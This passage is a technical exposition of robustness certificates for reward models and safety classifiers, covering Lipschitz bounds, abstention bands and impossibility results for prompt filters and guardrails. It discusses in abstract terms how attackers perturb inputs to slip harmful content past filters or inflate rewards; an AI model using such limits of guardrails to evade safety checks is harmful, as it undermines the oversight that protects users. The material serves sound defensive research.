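# Robustness guarantees for learned reward models and safety classifiers under input perturbation

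## What a certificate for a learned score claims

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that if the input to a particular trained model changes by no more than a stated amount, its output changes by no more than another stated amount. Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers and aircraft controllers, but the idea applies to any learned function that turns an input into a number. We call such a function a score function and write it s.

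Reward models and safety classifiers are both score functions. A reward model rates how good a response or an action is. Developers usually train it on human comparisons and then use its scores to train another model. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), for instance, tests reward models that use a record of a robot's movements to score its progress towards a written goal. A safety classifier rates how likely content is to be harmful, and the system around it blocks whatever scores above a threshold. The guardrail classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) run on top of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Their last step is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a score between 0 and 1.

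### Where input errors come from

Small changes often affect the input that reaches the model. In an example from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), two scans of the same patient differ because the patient shifts, the light in the room changes or later processing adds noise. For text, *Reward Auditor* (2025) simulates typing errors, odd spacing around punctuation, and stray usernames or web links at the end of a prompt. Speech recognition adds transcription errors, which *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reproduces by converting text to audio and back. People also word the same request differently, and some deliberately change an input to get a harmful message past a filter or to earn a high reward for a bad answer.

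A worst-case bound covers all of these because it holds for every change up to a given size, whatever the cause. An average-case test reflects only the kinds of change the tester thought to sample, in the proportions sampled.

Random tests can suggest far more robustness than a verifier can prove. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, then checked whether small changes to a picture could move the output by more than a set amount. The pass rate under random changes was 100%. For the ordinarily trained networks, however, the verification program Marabou could prove the property for only 0.5% of the clothing pictures and none of the traffic signs. Some unproved pictures may have no counterexample, since a verifier can run out of time. Still, Casadio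 and colleagues attribute the high pass rate to random draws missing the harmful directions in an input space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the same point about harmful changes in general. Such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, and a proof against them does not need to assume that anyone intends harm.

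### The claim and its four ingredients

Let x be the true input and x′ the input that the model receives. The claim is:

**For all x and x′ in the domain D: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ η.**

Here d is a distance between inputs, ε is the input error and η is the score error. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, gave nearly this definition for a classifier's confidence scores. They wrote δ for the input error and ε for the score error, while *gRoMA* (2023) swaps the two letters, so it helps to check each paper's notation before comparing numbers.

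People have to supply D, d, ε and η, which verification software takes as given. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a yearly competition for such software. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit and a property with a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The program only has to determine whether the input condition implies the output condition.

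- **The domain D** is for whoever deploys the system to define. ISO/IEC asks for a list of attributes with limits, such as a maximum sentence length, or faces at least 40 by 40 pixels in size.
- **The distance d** should come from someone who knows what kind of error to expect. For sensor readings it might be the largest change in any one reading, for text the number of edits. It decides which inputs count as neighbours, so a proof about typing errors may have no bearing on paraphrases.
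- **The score error η** depends on what happens to the score afterwards. A classifier whose scores mostly lie far from the threshold can afford a larger η than one whose scores crowd around it.
- **The input error ε** ought to come from measurement where there is anything to measure.

ε is easiest to set when an instrument's data sheet gives its accuracy. Suppose a reward model for a robot arm reads the gripper's position from a sensor accurate to ±2 mm over a range of 800 mm, and the grip force from one accurate to ±0.5 newtons over a range of 50 newtons. The software rescales both readings to run from 0 to 1, so the tolerances become 2/800 = 0.0025 and 0.5/50 = 0.01. If d is the largest change in any one reading, ε = 0.01 covers both sensors. If d is the Euclidean distance, the errors accumulate across readings, so for 100 time steps, with 200 readings, ε = √(100 × 0.0025² + 100 × 0.01²),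 or about 0.10.

A tolerance limits the gap between the true value and one reading, so two readings of the same event can differ by up to twice the tolerance. The tolerance on some data sheets covers only 95% of readings. With 200 independent readings, almost every trajectory would then contain at least one error larger than ε, and the proof would not apply to it.

Text has no data sheet specifying how much an input is likely to vary, so somebody has to decide that, say, three typing errors are a small change. Against a deliberate attacker, ε is the limit of what the proof covers rather than an estimate of the change to expect, and the attacker can exceed it. Katz and colleagues left the choice of both numbers as an open problem in 2017, and for text it still looks like a matter of judgement.

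### One input or every input

The claim above is a global guarantee because both x and x′ range over the whole domain. A local guarantee fixes one of them and ensures only that inputs near that point get similar scores. However, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness.

Local guarantees are more common because, according to ISO/IEC, they are easier to specify. They are also easier to prove. Katz and colleagues checked one network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft at five arbitrary inputs, with an input error of 0.018. The guarantee held at three of the five points with a permitted score error of 0.01, at four with 0.02 and at all five with 0.03. The slowest of these proofs took more than ten hours on a single machine. For a global guarantee, their method had to encode two copies of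 the network, one for each input, and search a much larger region. It could handle networks of several hundred nodes for local guarantees, but only a few dozen for global ones. Those sizes are historical, but they give a rough idea of how much more computation a global guarantee needs.

The usefulness of a local guarantee depends on the input at which it is computed. Proofs at five test inputs give no guarantee around other inputs. A proof at the input x′ that has just arrived is more useful because it also covers the unknown true input x. Distance is symmetric, so if x′ is within ε of x, then x is within ε of x′. This approach requires a new computation for every input. A global guarantee requires only one, and sometimes takes the form of a Lipschitz constant L, which gives η = Lε for every ε.

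### A bounded score and an unchanged decision

Most published certificates concern decisions. They guarantee that the label stays the same for every input within ε of x. Suppose a safety classifier has threshold t, and changing the input by at most ε changes the score s(x) by at most η. If the margin |s(x) − t| is larger than η, the score cannot cross the threshold, so the label is certified. The certified radius of x is the largest ε for which such a proof succeeds.

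A stable decision, however, does not guarantee a stable score. With a threshold of 0.5, a score can climb from 0.55 to 0.95 while the decision stays "block". That may be fine for a filter, but not for a reward model whose raw score goes into training, where there may be no threshold and the size of the change matters. Engineers have the same need wherever a network estimates a quantity. For example, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by the European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied formal methods to the stability of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings.

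Many uses of reward models end in a decision about which of two responses is better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests current models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 by checking whether a paraphrase reverses an initially correct ranking. One score can fall by η while the other rises by η, so the ranking is safe only if the two scores lie more than 2η apart.

A classifier can almost never guarantee an unchanged decision within ε of every input. If we go from a text it allows to one it blocks in steps no larger than ε, two neighbouring inputs must get different decisions, so the global claim is false. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that only very artificial functions can satisfy the claim, since they would need a strip of width ε between the classes in which either answer is acceptable. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) creates this strip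 by giving its networks an extra output, "abstain". The guarantee becomes that no two inputs within ε of each other get different labels unless the network abstains on one of them. A bounded score needs no such strip, because scores are allowed to change gradually across the boundary.

### Sound, complete and probabilistic

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness cannot be sacrificed, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues report 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one, so a single error cancels fifteen correct answers. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce the input that causes it.

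Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers therefore compute a cautious bound instead. They stay sound, but "not verified" may mean either that the claim is false or that the bound was too loose. Errors in the code can also undermine a method that is sound on paper. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found earlier certifiers whose implementations an attacker could exploit.

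Some methods draw random samples and so have a small chance of error. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, a deterministic verifier never certifies a false claim, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, for example 0.1%. This probability comes from the verifier's own random draws and applies to each input separately. If the claim is false for a million inputs, a verifier with a 0.1% error probability could be expected to certify up to about a thousand of them.

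"Probabilistic" can also mean something weaker. *gRoMA* replaces the global claim with an estimate of the probability that two nearby inputs, drawn at random, get scores within the permitted difference. Because this estimate describes typical inputs, it can be very close to 1 even when an attacker can find a violation every time, so it is not a worst-case certificate.

### Stability without correctness

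The claim does not depend on whether the score is correct. A reward model that returns 7 for every response satisfies it with η = 0. If a safety classifier confidently passes a harmful message, a certificate at that message proves that the classifier will also pass every close variant. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true answer when the model is used, which no current method has.

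Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this to criticise how papers often describe the certified radius, as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example (the nearest input altered to cause an error). Strictly, the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If an input has already been tampered with, that neighbour may be the unaltered original, and the tampered version can have its own certificate. A certificate is therefore no evidence that an input is clean, and Cullen and colleagues worry that users will treat it as such evidence and drop other protections.

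The objection seems right, but the conditional claim still holds. If tampering moved the input by at most ε, and the certified radius at the received input is at least ε, the decision is the same as for the original input. The guarantee may not hold if the attacker moved the input by more than ε, and the certificate doesn't show whether that happened.

To combine correctness and robustness in a single figure, researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. Computing it requires labelled data, so it describes a test set and does not guarantee anything about a new input.

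### Testing and adversarial training

Testing can only give a lower bound on the worst case. If a search finds an input within ε that moves the score by 0.2, and a sound verifier proves that no input within ε moves it by more than 0.5, then the true worst case is between 0.2 and 0.5. The gap between the two bounds measures how much remains unknown. A search that finds nothing does not provide an upper bound, and many defences in this field held up until someone searched better.

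Adversarial training searches near each training example for the input on which the model does worst, then trains the model on that input. The simplest version takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), and the usual modern version, projected gradient descent, repeats such steps. This often makes models much harder to fool. But the search can miss the true worst case, so training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues explain. The resulting model may well be robust, but training doesn't prove that it is. A model can also have certificates without being robust. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, so every input has a certificate, but if the margins are small, all of those certificates are tiny.

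Training can still make proofs easier to obtain. Casadio and colleagues retrained their image classifiers with a penalty for moving the output too far, and the share of clothing pictures for which Marabou could prove the bound rose from 0.5% to 65.8%. They also tried a penalty based on the stricter Lipschitz condition, which ties the change in output to the size of the change in input. Marabou could then prove the same bound for 100% of clothing pictures and 97% of traffic signs, but it could not prove the Lipschitz condition for any picture.

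## When a guarantee exists: continuity, compactness and the choice of distance

Some score functions have no input error small enough to keep the score error below, say, 0.1 everywhere, and no verifier can change that. Three conditions from mathematical analysis separate the cases. From weakest to strongest:

- **Continuity.** For every input x and every η > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ η for every x′ within ε of x. The ε may differ from one x to the next.
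- **Uniform continuity.** For every η > 0 there is a single ε > 0 that works at every x in the domain.
- **The Lipschitz condition.** There is a number L such that |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′ in the domain.

Continuity alone gives a local guarantee around each input, but the radius may shrink towards zero across the domain. Uniform continuity gives a global guarantee: for every η > 0, a single radius ε works at every input. A Lipschitz function with constant L > 0 is uniformly continuous because ε = η/L works everywhere.

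The modulus of continuity holds all of these guarantees in one function:

**ω(ε) = the largest |s(x) − s(x′)| over all x and x′ in D with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.**

(If there is no largest value, take the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds.) The global claim holds exactly when ω(ε) ≤ η. Uniform continuity means that ω(ε) goes to zero as ε does, and the Lipschitz condition means that ω(ε) ≤ Lε. Researchers mostly work with L. Luo (2025) describes it in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* as a measure of worst-case sensitivity to small input changes. One number is easier to bound than a whole curve, but Lε can overstate how much the score changes. If scores run from 0 to 1 and L = 50, then Lε is 5 at ε = 0.1, although no score can move by more than 1.

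### The Heine–Cantor theorem

**If s is continuous on a compact set D, then s is uniformly continuous on D.**

In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact exactly when it is bounded and contains its boundary. Equivalently, whenever a collection of open balls covers the set, finitely many of those balls cover it. The proof uses this second property.

1. Choose η. By continuity, each x in D has a radius r(x) > 0 such that |s(y) − s(x)| ≤ η/2 for every y in D closer to x than r(x).
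2. Around each x, draw the ball of half that radius, r(x)/2. These balls cover D, since each x lies in its own ball.
3. By compactness, finitely many of them, with centres x₁, …, xₙ, still cover D. Let ε be the smallest of the n numbers r(xᵢ)/2. It is positive, because it is the minimum of finitely many positive numbers.
4. Take any y and y′ in D with d(y, y′) ≤ ε. Some ball contains y, so y is closer to its centre xᵢ than r(xᵢ)/2. By the triangle inequality, y′ is closer to xᵢ than r(xᵢ)/2 + ε, which is at most r(xᵢ).
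5. Both s(y) and s(y′) therefore lie within η/2 of s(xᵢ), so they differ by at most η.

Continuity gives the radii in step 1. Compactness is needed only in step 3, where it reduces an infinite collection of radii to a finite one. Infinitely many positive radii can come arbitrarily close to zero, and then no single ε would work.

The robot-arm reward model from the previous section meets both conditions if its network uses only continuous operations and the software clips each of its 200 rescaled readings to the range from 0 to 1. The possible inputs then form a closed cube in 200 dimensions. Without clipping, a faulty sensor could send the model an input outside the cube.

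### What fails without the assumptions

The function s(x) = x² is continuous on the whole number line, but its domain is unbounded. Moving from x to x + ε changes the score by 2xε + ε². With ε = 0.001, the change is about 0.002 near x = 1 and about 2,000 near x = 1,000,000. It grows without limit as x increases, so ω(0.001) is infinite. On the interval from 0 to 10, ω is finite, with ω(ε) = 20ε − ε². Attention, the central operation of transformer language models, also has a useful bound only on a bounded domain, as a later section explains.

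Even on a bounded set of inputs, a continuous function can change by an arbitrarily large amount under a small perturbation if the set is missing part of its boundary. The function 1/x is continuous for 0 < x ≤ 1, but it falls from 1,000 to 500 between x = 0.001 and x = 0.002, and it is even steeper closer to zero.

Without continuity, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the score, even on a compact domain. Suppose the score s is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, and is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. However small ε is, there are two inputs within ε of each other, on either side of 0.5, whose scores differ by 1. A hard rule inside a scoring system, such as "add one point if the reading exceeds 0.5", can cause the same jump.

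The square root is continuous on the compact interval from 0 to 1, so the theorem applies, but the function has no Lipschitz constant. Its modulus is ω(ε) = √ε, with the largest change at zero. There, an input error of 0.0001 can move the score by 0.01, which is 100 times as much, and an error of 0.00000001 can move it by 0.0001, which is 10,000 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the error shrinks, so no L is large enough for every pair of inputs. The modulus still gives a guarantee, η = √ε, without a Lipschitz constant.

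### From existence to a number

The Heine–Cantor theorem guarantees that some ε exists for each η, but it gives no way to find that ε. Suppose a score on a compact set is 0 for inputs up to 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at 0.500001, and stays there. The score is continuous, so the theorem applies, but for η = 0.1 the largest workable ε is 0.0000001. This is no help if the sensor measuring the input is accurate only to 0.01.

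The obvious way to find a value is to try inputs on a grid. To bring every point of the unit square within 0.05 of a grid point in each coordinate, we need ten values per axis (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), or 100 points. In d dimensions we need 10^d points. The 200 readings of the robot arm would need 10^200, and a vector of 768 numbers, the size that the smaller BERT model uses internally, would need 10^768, both too many for any computer to try.

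Even a complete grid would not be a proof on its own, because a spike 0.01 wide fits between two grid points and leaves every grid score unchanged. To exclude spikes we need a slope bound L, which guarantees that the score at any point differs from the score at the nearest grid point by at most 0.05L. But if we know L, we already have η = Lε without a grid. The grid then helps only with finer questions, such as whether the score stays below a threshold t throughout some region. The score does stay below t if every grid score in the region is below t − 0.05L.

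*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this work with the attacker's. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and an attacker raises the score by at least 0.01 with each step. The attack then needs at most 100 steps in any number of dimensions. A defender who divides each axis into 25 parts has 625 cells to check in 2 dimensions and about 10^14 in 10. The comparison assumes that the defender checks cells one by one, and Bhatt and colleagues concede that a defence which generalises across cells may not have to. The methods in the later sections avoid checking each cell by bounding the score over a whole region at once.

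### Text is a finite set

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model in use has a limit on length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 512, there are more than 10^2292 sequences of full length, but the number is still finite. On a finite set the theorem is trivial. If ε is smaller than the smallest distance between two different texts, the only text within ε of x is x itself, so η = 0.

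This works for any score, even one that assigns each text a random number. Any score between 0 and 1 is also Lipschitz under edit distance, with L ≤ 1, because two different texts are at least 1 apart. But that bound still allows a single edit to change the score from 0 to 1.

So for text, proving that a score is uniformly continuous gives no useful guarantee. The useful quantities are the values of ω at distances large enough for the text to change, such as ω(1), ω(2) and ω(3) for one, two and three edits. How useful these values are depends on which texts are neighbours under the chosen distance.

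### Which texts count as neighbours

Edit distance is easy to compute and suits typing errors and small-scale tampering, but it ignores meaning. "You should take both medicines at once" and "You should not take both medicines at once" are one word apart, while a faithful paraphrase can be ten edits away. If a classifier is certified to keep its score nearly constant under any single-word edit, it must score the safe advice and the dangerous advice almost the same. A later section covers methods for certifying robustness under edit distance.

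Embedding distance is only a partial remedy, because it can be small even when negation reverses a text's meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and its developers train it to place texts of similar meaning close together. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields (2026)* compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.96 in the embedding model SONAR. It rose to 0.98 after one of the sentences was negated. If we scale the vectors to length 1, those similarities correspond to distances of about 0.28 and 0.20. Any ε large enough to cover the harmless rewording therefore also covers the negation.

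Other tests also show that embedding models can fail to place a sentence clearly closer to a paraphrase than to its negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about a polar bear study and obesity with a paraphrase and a negated version. Most of the general-purpose embedding models it tested did not place the paraphrase clearly closer. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a similar problem in two models that match descriptions to audio recordings. A negated description was at least as close to the version without the negation as to a paraphrase. When a description excluded a sound, both models still tended to match it to recordings that contained the sound. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examines the problem in AI agents, some of which use a threshold on embedding similarity as an approval check.

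The vectors carry some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts the vector in an image–text model's text encoder by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. A classifier could in principle detect that shift, but its score would have to change steeply. Moving from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of 0.20 requires L of at least 4. At the distance of the harmless rewording, 0.28, the Lipschitz bound then lets the score change by about 1.1, which is no constraint on a score between 0 and 1. A distance that gave more weight to the "not" direction would make it easier to detect negation while keeping a useful bound for harmless rewordings, but somebody would have to find such a direction for every change of meaning that matters.

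We can also measure distance between the vectors that the classifier's own network computes internally. Training has shaped these vectors for the task, so a "not" that matters for safety may move them further than it moves a general-purpose embedding. But a ball of radius ε around such a vector contains many vectors that no text produces, and there is no simple way to list the texts whose vectors do fall inside. Changing one character might move the vector well outside the ball. A proof in this space applies to vectors and doesn't by itself show whether a particular rewording is covered. The section on internal representations discusses that question.

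### Why a decision cannot be stable everywhere

The previous section showed that a classifier that gives both answers must give different answers to some pair of neighbours. For continuous inputs, the result is stronger because it holds for every ε, however small.

Any classifier that uses both labels, "safe" and "unsafe", on a connected domain has boundary points, which are inputs with differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them. No robustness guarantee can hold at a boundary point, however small the radius. To see why such points must exist, suppose the classifier were a continuous function from the domain to the two labels. Every input would then have a neighbourhood with the same label as itself, so the safe inputs would form an open set, and so would the unsafe ones. But a connected space, such as a line or a cube, is by definition one that cannot be divided into two non-empty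 open sets with no overlap. One of the sets would therefore be empty, and the classifier would give every input the same label.

This argument does not carry over to text. In a finite set of texts, each text is an isolated point, so every classifier is continuous. The previous section's step-by-step argument still applies, because a sequence of single edits can turn any text into any other. Under edit distance, every classifier is therefore stable everywhere when ε is below 1, but no classifier that uses both labels is stable everywhere when ε is 1 or more.

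### The uncertain band

A certificate for the score itself avoids this problem. Where the system needs a decision, it can have a third answer, "uncertain", for scores near the threshold. The score error η determines how wide this band must be, and there are two versions:

- **Width η.** Allow below t − η/2, block above t + η/2, and answer "uncertain" in between. Scores that lead to opposite definite answers then differ by more than η, so no two inputs within ε of each other can get them.
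- **Width 2η.** Answer "uncertain" from t − η to t + η. A definite answer on the received input then matches the answer that the plain threshold would give on the true input.

If t = 0.5, L = 2 and ε = 0.05, then η = 0.1, so the narrower band runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the wider one from 0.4 to 0.6.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* builds the same idea into networks with many classes. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, Kᵢ an upper bound on that score's Lipschitz constant, and j the class with the highest score. The "abstain" output gets the score max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, where (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε bounds how much a change of size ε can raise class i's score relative to class j's. The network abstains if this maximum exceeds yⱼ, so a definite answer has a certified radius of at least ε. Computing the abstain score with ε/2 is enough to prevent conflicting answers at distance ε, for the same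 reason that the narrower band above is half as wide.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that any classifier can be given a guarantee without training a new network, by keeping its answers wherever a stability proof exists and abstaining elsewhere. For a classifier that can't be changed, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) requires stability only for inputs labelled with confidence above a threshold, and computes the lowest threshold for which the guarantee holds. This threshold determines how wide a band of low-confidence inputs the guarantee must exclude.

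The same work also defines a one-sided guarantee, which forbids changes into a particular class. This suits a safety filter whose operator worries mainly about harmful text getting through. The operator can get this guarantee by lowering the blocking threshold from t to t − η. The filter then blocks any text whose true score is above t, even with an input error of ε, but it also blocks harmless texts with scores just below t.

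Every band has a drawback of this kind. *Playing it Safe* (2019) shows that widening the band catches more adversarial inputs but also refuses more ordinary ones. Exact distances to the boundary take too much computation for neural networks, so its baseline decides whether to abstain by running an attack on each input, which tests robustness but does not certify it. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the extra error under attack is comparable to the ordinary extra error plus a term for the susceptibility of the decision boundary. In the worst case, the susceptibility term remains even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly. A band does little harm when few real inputs fall near the threshold, which the operator can measure.

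### Impossibility results for prompt filters

Several recent papers argue that no prompt filter can be perfect, and Bhatt and colleagues use the mathematics of this section to make that argument. They consider a wrapper, a function that rewrites each prompt before the language model sees it. They show that if the space of prompts is connected, no continuous wrapper can make every prompt safe while leaving every already safe prompt unchanged.

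In this proof, a prompt is safe if its harm score is below t. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged contains its own boundary. It also contains every safe prompt, so it contains the boundary of the safe region. If the space is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, that boundary has at least one point z outside the safe region, with a score of exactly t. The wrapper leaves z unchanged, so z remains unsafe.

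This failure is weak because z sits exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues say it is harmless if the model's behaviour at that score is benign. They also have a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold, but it requires the score to rise steeply at the boundary compared with how much the wrapper can lower it.

In their experiment, discontinuous wrappers did much better than a smooth one. They arranged prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo on a grid by how indirectly each prompt asked for harmful content and how much authority it claimed. The prompts filled 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. The smooth wrapper, which they designed to move prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal score, left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. A discontinuous wrapper that could move each prompt by up to eight grid steps left no cells unsafe.

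Real prompts are token sequences, so the connectedness assumption fails too. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample with just two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, where the wrapper replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one. Similarly, for any finite set of prompts, a wrapper that replaces each unsafe prompt with a fixed harmless one and leaves the others unchanged has all three properties, although building it requires knowing which prompts are unsafe.

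They answer that one can always extend scores on finitely many prompts to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem applies. That is true, but the point z may then lie between texts and match no prompt that anyone could type, so the extension doesn't show that any actual prompt gets through. They also prove directly for finite sets that a wrapper that makes everything safe and leaves safe prompts unchanged must send two different prompts to the same output. As they acknowledge, a filter that replaces harmful prompts does this on purpose. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, which guards against mistakes in the derivation but cannot show that the assumptions fit real prompts. By their own account, the theorems do not cover classifiers that reject prompts, which is how most safety classifiers work.

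Other impossibility results don't rely on connectedness. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model that represents instructions and data in one shared space cannot separate them perfectly, and calls this an indistinguishability problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) works with bit strings and shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters much faster than the model they protect cannot detect certain adversarial prompts.

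*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) also works directly with strings, but it studies filters on a model's output. If the model can produce every finite string, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given string breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a filter with only finitely many errors could be corrected with a list of exceptions, and the corrected filter would be such an algorithm.

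If output length is limited, the set of forbidden strings is finite and a perfect filter exists, just as the Heine–Cantor theorem guarantees that an ε exists for every η. Amer and colleagues do not determine what resources it would take to build or run such a filter. They also point out that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still have a very low average error, because the strings it gets wrong may almost never occur.

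## Computing a bound for all inputs from the network's weights

If the Lipschitz constant L is known, multiplying it by the input error ε gives the global guarantee η = Lε. The robot-arm reward model had a Euclidean input error of about 0.10, so L = 2 would give η of about 0.2.

L also gives a certified radius, the distance from an input x within which a safety classifier's label cannot change. For a classifier with threshold t, the radius is |s(x) − t| / L. With s(x) = 0.9, t = 0.5 and L = 2, the radius is 0.2. The system already needs one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) to compute s(x), so the certificate adds only simple arithmetic.

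A classifier with several classes has a vector of scores F(x), and the class y with the highest score wins. Brau and colleagues give the radius as

**r(x) = (F_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x)) / (2^(1/q) · L),**

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector in the p-norm and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For Euclidean distance, p = q = 2 and the extra factor is √2. It arises because the output vector as a whole can move by at most Lε. If the winning score falls by a and another rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lε)², so the gap closes by at most √2 · Lε. When a reward model compares two responses, the factor is 2, for the reason given earlier.

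Many safety classifiers end in a sigmoid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, corrects the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant from 1, the value given in earlier work, to 1/4. If a classifier's raw score has constant L, its final score therefore has a constant of at most L/4. However, the raw score gives a better bound on the radius. With L = 1, a threshold of 0.5 and a raw score of 4, the sigmoid output is 0.98, and dividing its margin of 0.48 by 0.25 gives a radius of 1.9. The raw score is 4 away from the corresponding threshold of 0, so the radius is at least 4.

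### Multiplying the layers

A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which compute Wx + b, with activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces each negative number by zero. The product bound combines the constants of these steps:

1. In a linear layer the bias b cancels when we subtract two outputs, leaving W(x − x′). Its length is at most ‖W‖₂ times the length of x − x′, where the spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.
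2. ReLU has slope 0 or 1 everywhere, so it never moves two vectors further apart.
3. If one function has constant L₁ and the next has constant L₂, applying both in turn multiplies a distance by at most L₂L₁.

For a network with K linear layers, this gives

**L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ · … · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂.**

The bound holds for every input, however large, so it doesn't require a compact domain or clipped sensor readings. The next section covers standard attention layers, which have no such bound.

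Programs usually estimate a spectral norm by power iteration. They multiply a random vector by W and its transpose in turn, rescale it each time, and stop when the stretch factor settles. Stopping early gives an underestimate, which matters when auditing a certificate. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) adapted power iteration to convolutions, whose full matrices are too large to write out. They also extended the product bound to any program that software can differentiate.

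A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show what the bound misses:

**s(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|.**

The first layer's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its spectral norm is 2, because it maps the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (√2, −√2), which has length 2, and maps no unit vector to a longer one. The second layer adds the outputs of the two units, and its matrix (1, 1) has norm √2. The product bound is therefore 2√2, or about 2.83. The true constant is √2, because x₁ + x₂ changes by at most √2 when the input moves a distance of 1.

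The first layer's norm of 2 includes the changes in both hidden units. But x₁ + x₂ and its negative are never both positive, so at most one unit is on at a time and ReLU removes the other's change. The product bound combines two worst cases that cannot happen together, so every certified radius is half as large as it could be. Measuring distance by the largest change in any one input does not help. The norm of a matrix is then the largest sum of absolute weights in a row, and the product is 4 while the true constant is 2.

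### Why the gap grows with depth

The product bound is exact only if each linear layer's most-stretched direction, after passing through the activation, lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which the directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction. In wide networks of this kind, each activation layer makes the product bound too large by a further factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its product bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

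They also trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic problem with two inputs, few enough for a grid search to get close to the true Lipschitz constant. Their refinement, SeqLip, accounts for how well neighbouring layers align.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product bound ÷ grid search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
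| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant less than tripled between 4 and 10 layers, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product bound was about 36 million. With that bound, a margin of 10 between the top two classes would give a certified radius of 0.0000002, which is too small to be useful.

Part of the gap comes only from how the weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network computes the same function. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that such rescaling can make the product bound as large as we like. A large product bound is therefore weak evidence that a network is sensitive.

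### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, every hidden unit stays either on or off, and the slope is a fixed matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of that matrix over all on/off patterns that some input produces. The |x₁ + x₂| network has two patterns that matter, but a network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n.

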